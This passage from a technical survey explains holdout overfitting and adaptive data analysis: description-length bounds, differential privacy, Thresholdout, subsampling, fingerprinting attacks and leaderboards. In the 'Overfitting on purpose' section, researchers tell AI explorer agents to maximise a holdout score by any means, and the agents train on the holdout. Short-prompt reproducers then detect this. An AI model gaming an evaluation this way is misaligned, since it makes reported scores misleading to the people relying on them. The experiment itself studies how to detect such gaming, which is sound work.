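In a second experiment, the researchers restricted the explorer's input instead. After each submission, the mechanism reported only whether the model had beaten the best so far, not its score. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also publishes a rounded score. The run stopped after 50 queries or 7 improvements. On all eight tasks, these explorers did as well on the reserve set as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. The researchers think this is because an agent mostly chooses between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in yes-or-no feedback.

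The bound for this experiment depends on how many ways the improvements could have been arranged among the 50 submissions. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so for the jth improvement there are C(49, j − 1) ways to choose the positions of the other j − 1 from the remaining 49. For the seventh, that is about 14 million. The researchers split the 5% failure probability equally over the seven checkpoints, so all seven margins hold together with probability at least 95%. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. It would be 6.2 points for fifty yes/no answers with no limit on the number of improvements.

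For accuracy, where each answer is right or wrong, a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's narrows the interval when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, at 94%, the interval shrinks from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. On ImageNet, where the explorers trained from scratch and reached 66%, the interval hardly narrows. On the five classification tasks, results on the holdout and the reserve set differed by 0 to 1.9 points, always within the intervals. When the intervals of an early and a late checkpoint do not overlap, the explorer has made real progress.

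### Overfitting on purpose

If a model with a large gap has no short description, its advantage should vanish when a reproducer works from a short prompt. To test this, the researchers made the explorers overfit by giving them the holdout examples and telling them to maximise the holdout score by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the holdout, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The explorers soon found that the best exploit was to train on the holdout.

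Of 102 checkpoints, 38 scored more than 10% better, in relative terms, on the holdout set than on the reserve set. The researchers gave reproducers 128-token prompts and flagged a checkpoint whenever the explorer's holdout score beat the reproducer's by more than 5%. They flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

This is a good result, but the test was easy. An explorer that trains on the holdout gains an advantage that no reproducer can copy without the holdout, and the reproducers were also instructed to ignore any advice to use holdout data. The researchers say they did not aim to model every subtle form of overuse. An explorer that picks the luckiest of several hundred similar models might gain a point, well below the 5% threshold. The 38 checkpoints also come from repeated measurements of a few runs on eight tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 38 independent successes.

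### What the prompt bound covers

The one-bit bound applies to the explorer's own models. The short-prompt bound applies only to the reproducer's model, because only that model depends on the holdout through the prompt alone. A close match between the two models suggests that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it proves nothing about the explorer's model.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) offers one way to close this gap, by certifying a complicated model through a simpler one. If the complicated model gets an example wrong, either the simple model gets it wrong too or the two disagree. The complicated model's population risk is therefore at most the simple model's risk plus the rate at which they disagree, and a developer can measure that rate on fresh examples without labels. With 5,000 such examples and 5% disagreement, the certificate for the explorer's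 model would be 6.7 percentage points weaker than the reproducer's. The certificate can be much weaker even when the two models are equally accurate, because two models that are each right 94% of the time can disagree on as many as 12% of examples.

The prompt bound is also loose, because it treats every possible string of up to 32 tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the margin is about 20 points, which is not very informative for a model whose measured accuracy is 94%. With ImageNet's 25,000 examples, the margin is still almost 9 points.

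A more awkward question is whether the reproducer is a legitimate decoder. Arora and Zhang's referee knows nothing that anyone learned from the holdout, but Claude Opus was trained on text written long after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared. One of the published prompts for CIFAR-10 asks for "BatchNorm", which takes a token or two, while Arora and Zhang's referee needs about 100 bits of explanation for it. Examples that the model memorised in training would also bypass the limit on the prompt, just as they bypass a limit on answers.

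The researchers give two reasons to doubt that memory explains their results. The explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did badly when the prompt was very short. Both observations are evidence against an agent remembering a complete winning recipe, but they are weaker evidence against partial memory. The small differences between the holdout and the reserve set are also weak evidence against memorisation. For most tasks the researchers made the two sets by randomly splitting one public evaluation set, so an agent that had memorised that set would do well on both halves. This problem does not apply to the gene-expression data because they are synthetic.

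### Using a language model to count

Most strings of 32 tokens are gibberish, and a compressor would never write them. A tighter bound can exploit this by dividing the failure probability unequally. Before anyone sees the holdout, the developer fixes a probability P(m) for every possible prompt m, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1, and allows prompt m a failure probability of δ·P(m). The total is still at most δ, and the margin for prompt m becomes

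gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(m)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The more probable a prompt is under the fixed distribution, the smaller its margin. This distribution is called a *prior*, and the formula is a simple case of PAC-Bayes theory, which also covers a developer who picks a model at random from a distribution learned from the data. A language model is a natural prior because it assigns a probability to any text. If it could predict the agents' prompts with an average loss of 4 bits per token, the margin of 20 points would fall to about 10.

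Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, computed upper limits on the test error of image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. The developer writes one text for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose text fits best. They took the prior over texts from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and computed the limits on the same data they used to choose the texts. With hand-written texts for ImageNet, the test error was 25.6%. The limit was 44.8% when all texts were counted as equally likely and 31.9% with the language-model prior. With texts found by greedy search for CIFAR-10, the test error was 2.8%, and the language-model prior lowered the limit from 12.8% to 6.3%.

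A model with a tighter error bound can have a higher test error. With only 20 images per class on CIFAR-10, the prompts found by search had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63%, while a classifier trained on CLIP's features had a test error of 3.8% and a bound above 100%. Akinwande and colleagues also warn that their bounds are valid only if CLIP's image encoder never saw the data in training, which they could not check because CLIP's training data are not public.

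When data are scarce, the choice of prior can decide whether a bound limits the error at all. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that detects hate speech, using at most 160 labelled examples. As the prior, they compared a language model with no context and the same model after it had read a sentence explaining the task. The explanation makes a prompt like "Is this hate speech?" far more probable. They report that it lowered the upper limit on the error from 73% to 47% at the same sample size, while the prompt's test error was 11%. These figures seem to omit a factor of two in the last term of the paper's own formula. With that factor, the limits are above 100% and about 61%. The informed prior still turns a useless limit into a weak one, but the improvement is less impressive than published.

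Nobody has yet built such a prior for the prompts that research agents write, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* leaves the problem open. The compressor wrote the text-modelling prompts in a dense shorthand of abbreviations and numbers, to which a language model trained on ordinary prose would assign low probability. A prior tuned to that shorthand would give better margins, as long as the tuning didn't use the holdout.

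### Compressing the examples or the parameters

Two other methods go by the name of compression. They certify a model from its training data and need no holdout.

*Sample compression* applies when a developer can rebuild the finished model from a small part of the training set. The short description is then the list of chosen examples, and the training algorithm is the decoder. Some algorithms, such as support vector machines, work this way by nature. Pick-to-Learn makes any learning algorithm work this way, as *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) explains:

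1. Start with an initial model and an empty set of chosen examples.
2. Test the model on the whole training set and add the example with the largest loss to the chosen set.
3. Retrain the model on the chosen set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model makes no errors on the examples outside the chosen set.

The examples outside the chosen set serve as a holdout, although they influenced which examples the algorithm chose. Suppose the algorithm stops after choosing 100 of 10,000 examples. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 examples, and a union bound over them limits the population risk to 5.6%. Pick-to-Learn also has a property called *preference*, which means that deleting some of the examples it did not choose would not change its choice. The best bound for procedures with this property gives 1.3% in the same case. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds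 Are Tight* that no better bound can hold for all such procedures.

*Parameter compression* counts the bits that store the model's learned numbers. It gives no useful limit for a large network trained from scratch, but it works when a developer makes a small change to an existing one. Lamb and colleagues certified language-model judges, which decide whether another model's answers are safe, by freezing the base model and training only a tiny adaptor. For Llama Guard 3, a judge with 32 layers, they reduced the adaptor to one 2-bit number per layer, or 64 bits. Each layer also had a 16-bit scale, adding 512 bits, and replacing these with a single scale for the whole network cut the total from 576 bits to 80. By the counting formula, with 10,000 examples, the margin falls from 14.2 points to 5.4. The billions of frozen parameters add nothing to the length because they belong to the decoder,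 so the limit holds only if nobody used the certification examples to train the base model.

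## Adding noise to the answers

A count of possible transcripts or descriptions gives a useful margin only when the count is small, but analysts often want numerical answers, which have many possible values. Reporting a hundred exact accuracies on a holdout of 10,000 examples leaves a margin of 21.5 points, and other numerical questions can lead to much larger errors. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes an analyst who overfits with only two questions. The answer to the first is an average whose low-order digits encode every example in the data set. The analyst then asks for the average of a function that equals 1 on those examples and 0 on all others. This average is 1 on the data set and close to 0 in the population.

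An accuracy measured on 10,000 examples can be off by a percentage point through chance alone, so its low-order digits are of no use to an honest analyst. Adding random noise of about a point hides those digits and does little harm. A bound based on counting transcripts does not improve when noise is added, so a proof that benefits from the noise has to measure how strongly the answers depend on the particular examples in the holdout.

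### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced *differential privacy* in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that it also limits overfitting by an adaptive analyst. A randomised mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

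P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ

The number ε limits how much replacing one example can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Privacy researchers use these letters by convention, and here they don't stand for the gap and the failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality.

For example, replacing one of 10,000 examples changes a model's measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Suppose the mechanism adds noise with an average size of 1 point, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially and equally on both sides. Replacing the example then changes the probability of any reported value by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1%, so the answer is differentially private with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.

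Differential privacy has two properties that make it suitable for adaptive analysis. First, nothing the analyst does with a private answer can make it less private, as long as the analyst has no other access to the holdout. Second, a series of private answers is private as a whole, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. At worst, the values of ε add up, so 100 answers with ε = 0.01 each have a total ε of 1. A sharper theorem, which allows a δ of one in a million, gives a total of 0.54, and this total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

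Older definitions of stability required only that an algorithm's output change little when one example changes. Smith explains why this is not enough when the analyst is adaptive. A tiny change in one answer can lead the analyst to a completely different next question, so the whole process may be unstable even if every step is stable. Differential privacy instead limits how much the probabilities of the answers can change when one example changes. If two holdouts produce nearly the same distribution of answers, they also produce nearly the same distribution of next questions, however erratic the analyst is.

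### Why private answers are accurate on the population

The *transfer theorem* says that answers which are both private and accurate on the holdout are also accurate on the population. Suppose the answers are (ε, δ)-differentially private, and that with probability at least 1 − β every answer is within α of the holdout's average. Then, for any positive c and d,

P(some answer misses its population average by more than α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d) ≤ β/c + δ/d

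This version comes from *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy’s Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2020). Its proof is simpler than earlier ones and relies on a thought experiment in which somebody swaps the holdout after the analysis ends.

1. Run the whole interaction and keep the transcript. Discard the holdout and draw a replacement, giving each possible holdout the probability that it was the real one, given this transcript. By Bayes' rule, the transcript and the replacement have the same joint distribution as the transcript and the original. Anything that holds for the original with 95% probability therefore holds for the replacement with 95% probability.
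2. For each question, take the average answer over all possible replacements, weighted by their probabilities. This is the conditional average. The mechanism gave its answers before the swap, yet they must still be within α of the replacement's averages, except with probability β. If an answer were more than α + c from its conditional average, more than a share c of the replacements would miss it by more than α. Transcripts with such an answer can therefore have a total probability of at most β/c.
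3. Pick one example at random from the replacement. Without the transcript, it would be an ordinary draw from the population. Privacy ensures that fixing this example changes the probability of any set of transcripts by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from δ. By Bayes' rule, the transcript then changes the example's distribution by a similarly small factor. For any question with values between 0 and 1, the conditional average is therefore within e^ε − 1 + 2d of the population average, except with probability δ/d.
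4. Add the distance from the answer to the conditional average and the distance from there to the population average.

Dividing by the small numbers c and d adds little to the final margin. The chance of very large Gaussian noise falls so fast that the mechanism can make β and δ tiny with only a small increase in the margin, which depends on the confidence level only through the square root of a logarithm.

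### Splitting the data or adding noise

The transfer theorem gives an estimate of the data needed for k adaptive questions. If the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each answer, the total ε is roughly √k/(nσ). The noise contributes an error of about σ, and the leakage contributes about ε. Setting both equal to the desired accuracy α gives a holdout of about √k/α² examples. Using fresh data for each question takes about k/α². For 10,000 questions, adding noise therefore takes about 100 times as much data as one question needs, while using fresh data takes 10,000 times as much. In the worst case, no mechanism can improve on the √k growth.

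These rates leave out large constants. The table compares the theorem of Jung and colleagues for Gaussian noise, using the amount of noise that gives the smallest margin, with splitting at 95% confidence.

| Examples | Adaptive questions | Margin with a fresh split for each question (points) | Margin with Gaussian noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 16 |
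| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 25 | 10 |

With 10,000 examples, adding noise gives a wider margin than splitting the data, and both margins are much wider than the 6.0 points for a hundred yes/no answers. For a margin of 10 points, the two methods can answer the same number of questions, about 300, when there are about 150,000 examples.

Splitting does much better when the analyst adapts only a few times. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the best method depends largely on the number of *rounds of adaptivity*. This is the length of the longest chain in which each question depends on earlier answers. The boosting attack with 1,000 random labellings has only two rounds, because only the final majority vote depends on any answers. If an organiser scored the labellings on one half of 10,000 examples and the vote on the other half, the margin for all 1,001 scores would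 be 3.3 points. When the labellings and the vote share a holdout, the vote gains 10 points. Smith describes a mechanism that adjusts to the number of rounds without knowing where each one begins. With r rounds, its error grows roughly as √(r·log k/n).

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer makes it hard for an analyst to explore the data. Dwork and colleagues therefore protect only the holdout and let the analyst use the training set freely. Their mechanism, Thresholdout, has a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget of B failures. With each question, the analyst asks for the average of some function with values between 0 and 1, such as a model's loss.

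1. Before the first question, add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold T.
2. When a question arrives, refuse to answer if the budget has run out.
3. Otherwise calculate the function's average on the training set and on the holdout. Add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the threshold for this one comparison.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
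5. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with Laplace noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold T.

The paper's introduction describes step 5 as adding noise to the training average, but the algorithm and its proof use the holdout average.

The analyst can calculate the training average themselves, so the answer in step 4 reveals only that the holdout average is roughly the same. The noise in the comparison hides whether the two averages agreed closely or only just passed. Only failed comparisons use up privacy, so the total ε is 2B/(σn) however many questions the analyst asks. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as far fewer than n² of them overfit.

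The constants make this guarantee impractical. For 1,000 questions, five failures and a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 8.7 million holdout examples. SparseValidate, which gives only yes/no answers, has a margin of 4.1 points with the same limits and 10,000 examples.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables. The variables and labels were pure noise, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was larger than one standard deviation on each. The final classifier took a vote of the 500 variables with the largest training correlations. With an ordinary holdout, it appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both the training set and the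 holdout.

This figure is about what we would expect by chance. Roughly 5% of the noise variables, or about 500, pass the filter. Their correlations on the holdout average 1.5 standard deviations in the chosen direction. Together they shift the vote on each holdout example by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to get 63% of them right.

When the analyst made the same checks through Thresholdout, the classifier hardly overfitted the holdout. The reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true 50%, and the 4-point threshold explains the remaining error. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak relationship with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. These results, from 100 runs, show that the mechanism can prevent one natural kind of overfitting at a realistic sample size. However, the guarantee does not cover them, because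 the experiments used settings lower than the proof requires and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise.

### A common measure of leakage

Differential privacy and transcript counting cover different mechanisms. Releasing one exact bit about a person's record breaks differential privacy but adds only one bit to the transcript, while a noisy number can be very private and still have a huge number of possible values. Dwork and colleagues connect the two with *max-information*, the smallest number of bits k for which no output makes any data set more than 2ᵏ times as probable as it was before. The approximate version allows this bound to fail with probability β.

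Suppose that a conclusion goes wrong with probability at most p when the analyst chooses it without seeing the data. If the analyst chooses it after seeing an output with β-approximate max-information k, it goes wrong with probability at most

2ᵏ·p + β

A mechanism with N possible outputs has an approximate max-information of at most log₂(N/β) bits, so this formula gives a slightly weaker version of the description-length theorem. For a hundred yes/no answers, the bound is about 107 bits if β is 1%.

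A mechanism with δ = 0 has a max-information of at most 1.44·εn bits for any data, including data with dependent examples. If the examples are independent, the limit is much lower. For ε = 0.01, 10,000 examples and β = 1%, it is about 3 bits instead of 144. The bits from successive steps add up, so an analyst can mix noisy numbers with exact yes/no answers and still have a guarantee. Unlike the transfer theorem, the result also covers significance tests. Smith reports that Rogers and others later extended the result to mechanisms with a positive δ when the examples are independent.

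Max-information is a worst-case measure, apart from rare exceptions, whereas mutual information is an average over all data sets and outputs. Daniel Russo and James Zou, and later Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky, used mutual information to derive limits on overfitting. Jung and colleagues describe this work as starting from weaker assumptions and reaching weaker conclusions, since it limits the average error but not the chance of a large one.

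The difference between limiting max-information and limiting mutual information is large for strict tests. A mechanism that prints all 10,000 random yes/no labels of the holdout once in a thousand runs, and otherwise prints nothing, has only about 10 bits of mutual information. When it does print the labels, the analyst can overfit completely. For a test that wrongly rejects a true hypothesis once in a million times, 10 bits of max-information raise the error rate to at most about 0.1%, plus β. With 10 bits of mutual information, the best limit that Smith gives is 55%, and a remark by Dwork and colleagues implies that the rate can reach about 25%. A developer who needs a small, stated probability of a wrong conclusion therefore cannot rely only on a limit on mutual information, which measures average leakage.

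### Margins for the questions actually asked

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, say that worst-case bounds often fail to beat simple baselines, and that this is a major obstacle to using them. The bounds are loose partly because proofs tend to lose constant factors, and partly because the bounds must hold even for an analyst who is trying to overfit. To see which matters more, they built a strategy designed to overfit and compared its actual error with the best proved bound on 5,000 examples. For Gaussian noise the two were within a factor of 2.5, even with 50,000 questions, so better proofs could not improve the bound much in that setting. The gap was much larger for Thresholdout and grew with the number of questions.

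Their own method, Guess and Check, gives a margin that depends on what the analyst actually asks.

1. Split the data into a guess set and a holdout.
2. For each question, let any method at all use the guess set to propose an answer and a margin of error.
3. Compare the proposal with the holdout. If the holdout supports it, return it unchanged.
4. If not, return the holdout's average, rounded coarsely enough that the proposed margin is valid for it.

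The proof counts possible transcripts, as the SparseValidate proof does. The analyst learns something new about the holdout only from each failure's position and rounded number. Like the rule of Sun and colleagues, the method needs no limit set beforehand, and each failure makes later checks stricter. The proof no longer depends on the noise in the proposals, which only has to work well enough for them to pass the check.

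In experiments with up to 40,000 questions, Guess and Check answered roughly a hundred times as many questions as the best worst-case bound for Gaussian noise allowed. It beat splitting once there were about 2,000 examples. In one run on 30,000 examples, only four of 40,000 proposals failed, and the margins were almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. But in the researchers' test strategy, only the questions whose numbers were perfect squares were hard adaptive ones, about 200 of the 40,000. The researchers also tuned each method to this strategy. The margins remain valid for any analyst, but one who overfits more often would run into failures sooner and get wider margins.

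*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) uses random subsampling in place of specially designed noise, because random subsamples leak little information about the holdout. To report a model's accuracy, the mechanism draws examples at random from the holdout and returns the share the model gets right. For 100 questions with 1,000 draws each from a holdout of 10,000, the answers have at most about 58 bits of mutual information with the holdout, and the sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of up to 1.6 percentage points.

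Blanc's mechanism also needs data in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, and it is more precise for accuracies near 0% or 100%. Its general form works for answers that are categories, where it is unclear what adding noise would mean. Many training algorithms already use random subsamples, so they get part of this protection without modification. For accuracy questions, Blanc also proves a guarantee that holds with high probability.

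A public leaderboard benefits less. *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling* points out that the number of submissions can grow only polynomially with the size of the holdout, while the Ladder tolerates exponentially many. The error added by the draws also makes similar models harder to tell apart.

### Charging for questions and adding data

Any fixed holdout can reliably answer only a limited number of questions. The Everlasting Database (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) can answer questions indefinitely by charging for each one and spending the money on new examples. It works in rounds and measures prices in units of the cost of one example.

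1. Split the round's data into two equal halves.
2. For each question, calculate the average on both halves. If they agree to within half the promised accuracy τ, return the first half's average with a little noise.
3. Charge a low price for this answer, 96/(τ²i) for the i-th question in the database's history.
4. If the halves disagree, end the round. Charge the person who asked the question whatever the database still needs to buy three times as much new data, and answer the question from that.

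A round also ends when it reaches its maximum number of questions, and by then the low fees have raised enough to buy the new data. The old data become public training data, so analysts with little money benefit from other people's questions.

The database needs no information about who is asking or whether their questions are adaptive. Non-adaptive questions almost never make the two halves disagree, so a user who asks M of them pays at most about (96/τ²)(1 + ln M). For a user who adapts only to their own earlier answers, the total payment grows roughly with √M. Users can't get a misleading score by paying more, because the database stops answering from a set of examples once it detects overfitting.

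The prices are far too high for practical use. For answers accurate to within 5 points, a user who asks 1,000 non-adaptive questions may pay for about 304,000 examples, while a plain holdout needs about 2,100 to test 1,000 models on a fixed list. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are large and expect a tighter analysis to reduce them. They point out that one adaptive question can be very expensive, and that the price guarantee does not cover someone who builds on other users' answers. They propose a second version, based on Thresholdout, which limits the price of each question but costs more overall for both adaptive and non-adaptive users.

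The database has to replace its data after each round because the existing proofs could not handle a holdout that grows while the analyst is using it. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024) proved the first bounds for this case in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*. In their setting, examples arrive one at a time, and the analyst uses earlier answers to decide when to ask each question. The mechanism adds Gaussian noise to answers computed from the data collected so far, and the guaranteed margins can shrink as the data accumulate.

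They adapt the proof of Jung and colleagues by comparing each answer with the data available when the analyst asked the question. Because the data grow, the part of the margin that comes from δ is multiplied by the ratio of the final to the initial size of the data. If the data triple, the mechanism can compensate by cutting δ to a third, which raises ε only slightly because ε depends on the logarithm of δ.

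When the data tripled in size and the margin was 10 points, the number of questions they could answer grew with the square of the sample size, while with splitting it grew linearly. Their method also generally did better than using the static bound with fresh data for each batch of questions. Their proof assumes that every new example comes from the same population as the old ones, and they leave populations that change over time to future work.

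## How many adaptive questions one holdout can answer

With added noise, a holdout of n examples can answer about n² adaptive questions at a fixed accuracy. If the analyst fixed all the questions in advance, the same holdout could answer exponentially many. This gap raises the question of whether a better mechanism could answer far more than n² adaptive questions.

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient mechanism with a holdout of n examples stays accurate for more than about n³ adaptive questions. A mechanism is efficient if its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of examples and the number of bits in each. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Adding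 noise to the answers achieves this limit, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their theorem covers even very inaccurate mechanisms. On a scale from −1 to 1, the mechanism only has to answer slightly more than half of the questions to within 0.99. For comparison, a mechanism that always answered 0 would never be off by more than 1.

### Fingerprinting the holdout

Both proofs use *fingerprinting codes*, a technique for tracing pirated copies. Suppose a company streams a television series and hides a different pattern of marks in each subscriber's copy. Some subscribers mix their copies and post the result online. Wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the mixture must carry it too, so over many episodes the mixture resembles their copies more than anyone else's. The company cancels each pirate's subscription as soon as it identifies them.

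In the attack, the analyst corresponds to the company, the holdout examples to the pirates, and the mechanism's answers to the mixture. Steinke and Ullman's version works as follows.

1. The analyst sets up a population of 2,000n equally likely examples, and the mechanism receives n random draws as its holdout. The analyst knows the population but not the holdout.
2. The analyst picks a probability p at random and marks each example in the population +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The question asks for the average mark. In many rounds every example gets the same mark.
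3. The analyst rounds the answer to +1 or −1 and updates a score for every example. The score rises if the example's mark matches the rounded answer and falls if it does not. A match on a rare mark counts for more.
4. When an example's score passes a threshold, the analyst concludes that it is in the holdout and gives it the value 0 in all later questions.
5. The analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh marks.

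The mechanism has no access to the marks of examples outside the holdout, so these match its answers only by chance. After r rounds, the score of such an example is typically about √r away from zero. Accurate answers have to follow the marks inside the holdout, because the mechanism has no other information. The combined score of the holdout examples therefore rises by at least a constant amount per round, or about r/n for each example after r rounds. Once r is well above n², r/n is larger than √r, and the analyst can tell the two groups apart. After the analyst has found the whole holdout, the mechanism receives only zeros while nearly all of the population still carries marks, so it can only guess.

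A question has to specify a mark for every example, so a mechanism that could read all the marks could evade the attack by averaging them instead of using the data. The analyst therefore encrypts each mark with a key that is part of the example itself. The mechanism has keys only for its n holdout examples, so it cannot decrypt the other marks. The assumptions behind the limit of about n² questions depend on whether the attack needs this encryption and how strong the encryption must be.

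| Mechanism | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|
| Uses only the question's values on the holdout | Nothing further |
| Any efficient mechanism | One-way functions exist, and the number of possible examples grows faster than any power of n |
| Any mechanism, however slow | Each example has at least about n² bits |

*One-way functions* are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptography relies on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. If each example has n² bits, the keys can be long enough that no amount of computation can break the encryption, so there is no need to assume that one-way functions exist. Hardt and Ullman give genome studies as a real example of data with very long records, since a study may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions per patient.

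With shorter examples, unlimited computing time makes it possible to answer many more adaptive questions. If each example has d bits, a mechanism can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n/√d, but its running time grows exponentially with d, which makes it impractical for images or text.

### Combining procedures that are safe alone

Differential privacy, short transcripts and short descriptions all make it very unlikely that someone who sees only a procedure's output will find a question whose holdout average is far from its population average. This property is called *post hoc generalisation*. *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2018) proves that any mechanism with this property that answers k adaptive questions to within ε needs a holdout of order √k/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Adding Gaussian noise to the answers already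 achieves this rate, so a substantially better mechanism would need a proof that does not rely on post hoc generalisation.

The formula omits constants, so it doesn't give a sample size for a particular holdout. The number of questions grows with ε⁴n², so halving the margin ε for the same n reduces the number of questions by a factor of 16.

They also construct, for every n, a set of about log n procedures that each have nearly the best possible post hoc generalisation but lose it when all are run on the same data. Anyone who sees all the outputs can almost always find a question whose holdout average is wrong by nearly the largest possible amount. If the analyst has limited computing time, two procedures are enough to cause this failure, assuming that pseudorandom generators exist, which are algorithms that stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient test can tell from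 random.

Encryption shows how two procedures can together reveal holdout examples that neither reveals alone. One procedure publishes most of the holdout, encrypted with a key computed from the rest. The other publishes the key. The encrypted data are useless to an analyst who cannot break the code, and the key alone is only a short transcript. An analyst who has both can decrypt the examples.

Two teams may each show that their own procedure does not overfit, but they cannot therefore conclude that the holdout is still reliable after both have used it. They can if both relied on differential privacy or both counted transcripts, because those guarantees still hold when the procedures are combined, with a wider margin of error.

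### Mechanisms that use no randomness

Release tests are often deterministic, so the same model and holdout always give the same result. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of questions a deterministic mechanism can answer depends on the analyst's computing power. If pseudorandom generators exist, such a mechanism can answer about n² questions from an analyst with limited computing time, by extracting a few random bits from the holdout and stretching them into the noise it needs. An analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic mechanism fail within O(n·log n) questions, even if each question only scores examples 0 or 1.

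Their attack works by elimination. The population consists of 20n equally likely examples, and the analyst starts with a list of every possible holdout.

1. The analyst considers a series of questions. The first gives every example the value 0, and each later question changes one more example to 1, until all of them are 1.
2. The mechanism has no randomness, so the analyst can calculate what it would answer to each question for every holdout on the list.
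3. Accurate answers must go from near 0 at the start of the series to near 1 at the end. From one question to the next, only holdouts containing the changed example can produce a different answer. Somewhere in the series there is therefore a question on which the listed holdouts disagree. (The analyst leaves examples that appear in most of the listed holdouts at 1 throughout.)
4. The analyst asks that question. Any accurate answer eliminates at least a tenth of the list.

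With 10,000 examples, about 1.2 million questions narrow the list of possible holdouts to one, and the mechanism then has to give a wrong answer. An n² estimate would be 100 million questions.

This argument covers mechanisms that use only the question's values on the holdout. To cover all deterministic mechanisms, Cohen and colleagues hide the real examples in a huge set of possible ones and use random bits for each question's values on the others. The first version of their paper, from July 2026, proved the limit only when both sides could consult a shared source of random bits or when the set of possible examples was even larger. The current version needs neither condition, and the researchers used ChatGPT to obtain its proof. Cohen and colleagues also show that with b random bits the limit is of order n·log n + b, so a mechanism that answers n² questions needs about n² random bits.

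The attack uses only whether each answer is above or below one half, so it also works against a rule that returns just pass or fail. For such a rule, counting transcripts gives a guarantee for about 280 questions with 10,000 examples and a margin of 10 points, and the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of examples. No proof for deterministic rules could make it grow much faster, although the constants in the bound and the attack differ by a factor of thousands.

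A deterministic rule that caps the number of "yes" answers withstands the attack. Each question in the attack has at least a one-in-ten chance of a "yes", so a cap of five is reached after at most 50 questions on average, when the analyst has learned very little. Without a cap, the boosting attack can exploit the rule without unlimited computing power and with far fewer than n·log n questions.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

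The Ladder can handle far more than n² submissions, but a leaderboard with several criteria can lose this advantage, because many more models can become leaders under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi measure how many with *frontier capacity*, the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each model beats all earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting.

In the earlier example, three models have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the second model's loss is 0.4 and the first's is 0.5, a margin of 0.1. With all the weight on the second criterion, the third model's loss is 0.1 and the best earlier model's is 0.4, a margin of 0.3. All three models therefore count towards the frontier capacity at a margin of 0.1.

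With a single criterion, the capacity at this margin is 11, because a loss can take at most ten steps of 0.1 from 1 to 0. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity is 21 for two criteria and 101 for ten. If they may use any weighting, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For k submissions and frontier capacity M, the holdout size needed for a fixed accuracy is roughly

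log k + √min(k, M)

apart from factors that depend on log k and the number of criteria. With one ranking, M is a constant, and the holdout only has to grow with log k. With a number of criteria proportional to log k, M can be as large as k, and the holdout has to grow with √k.

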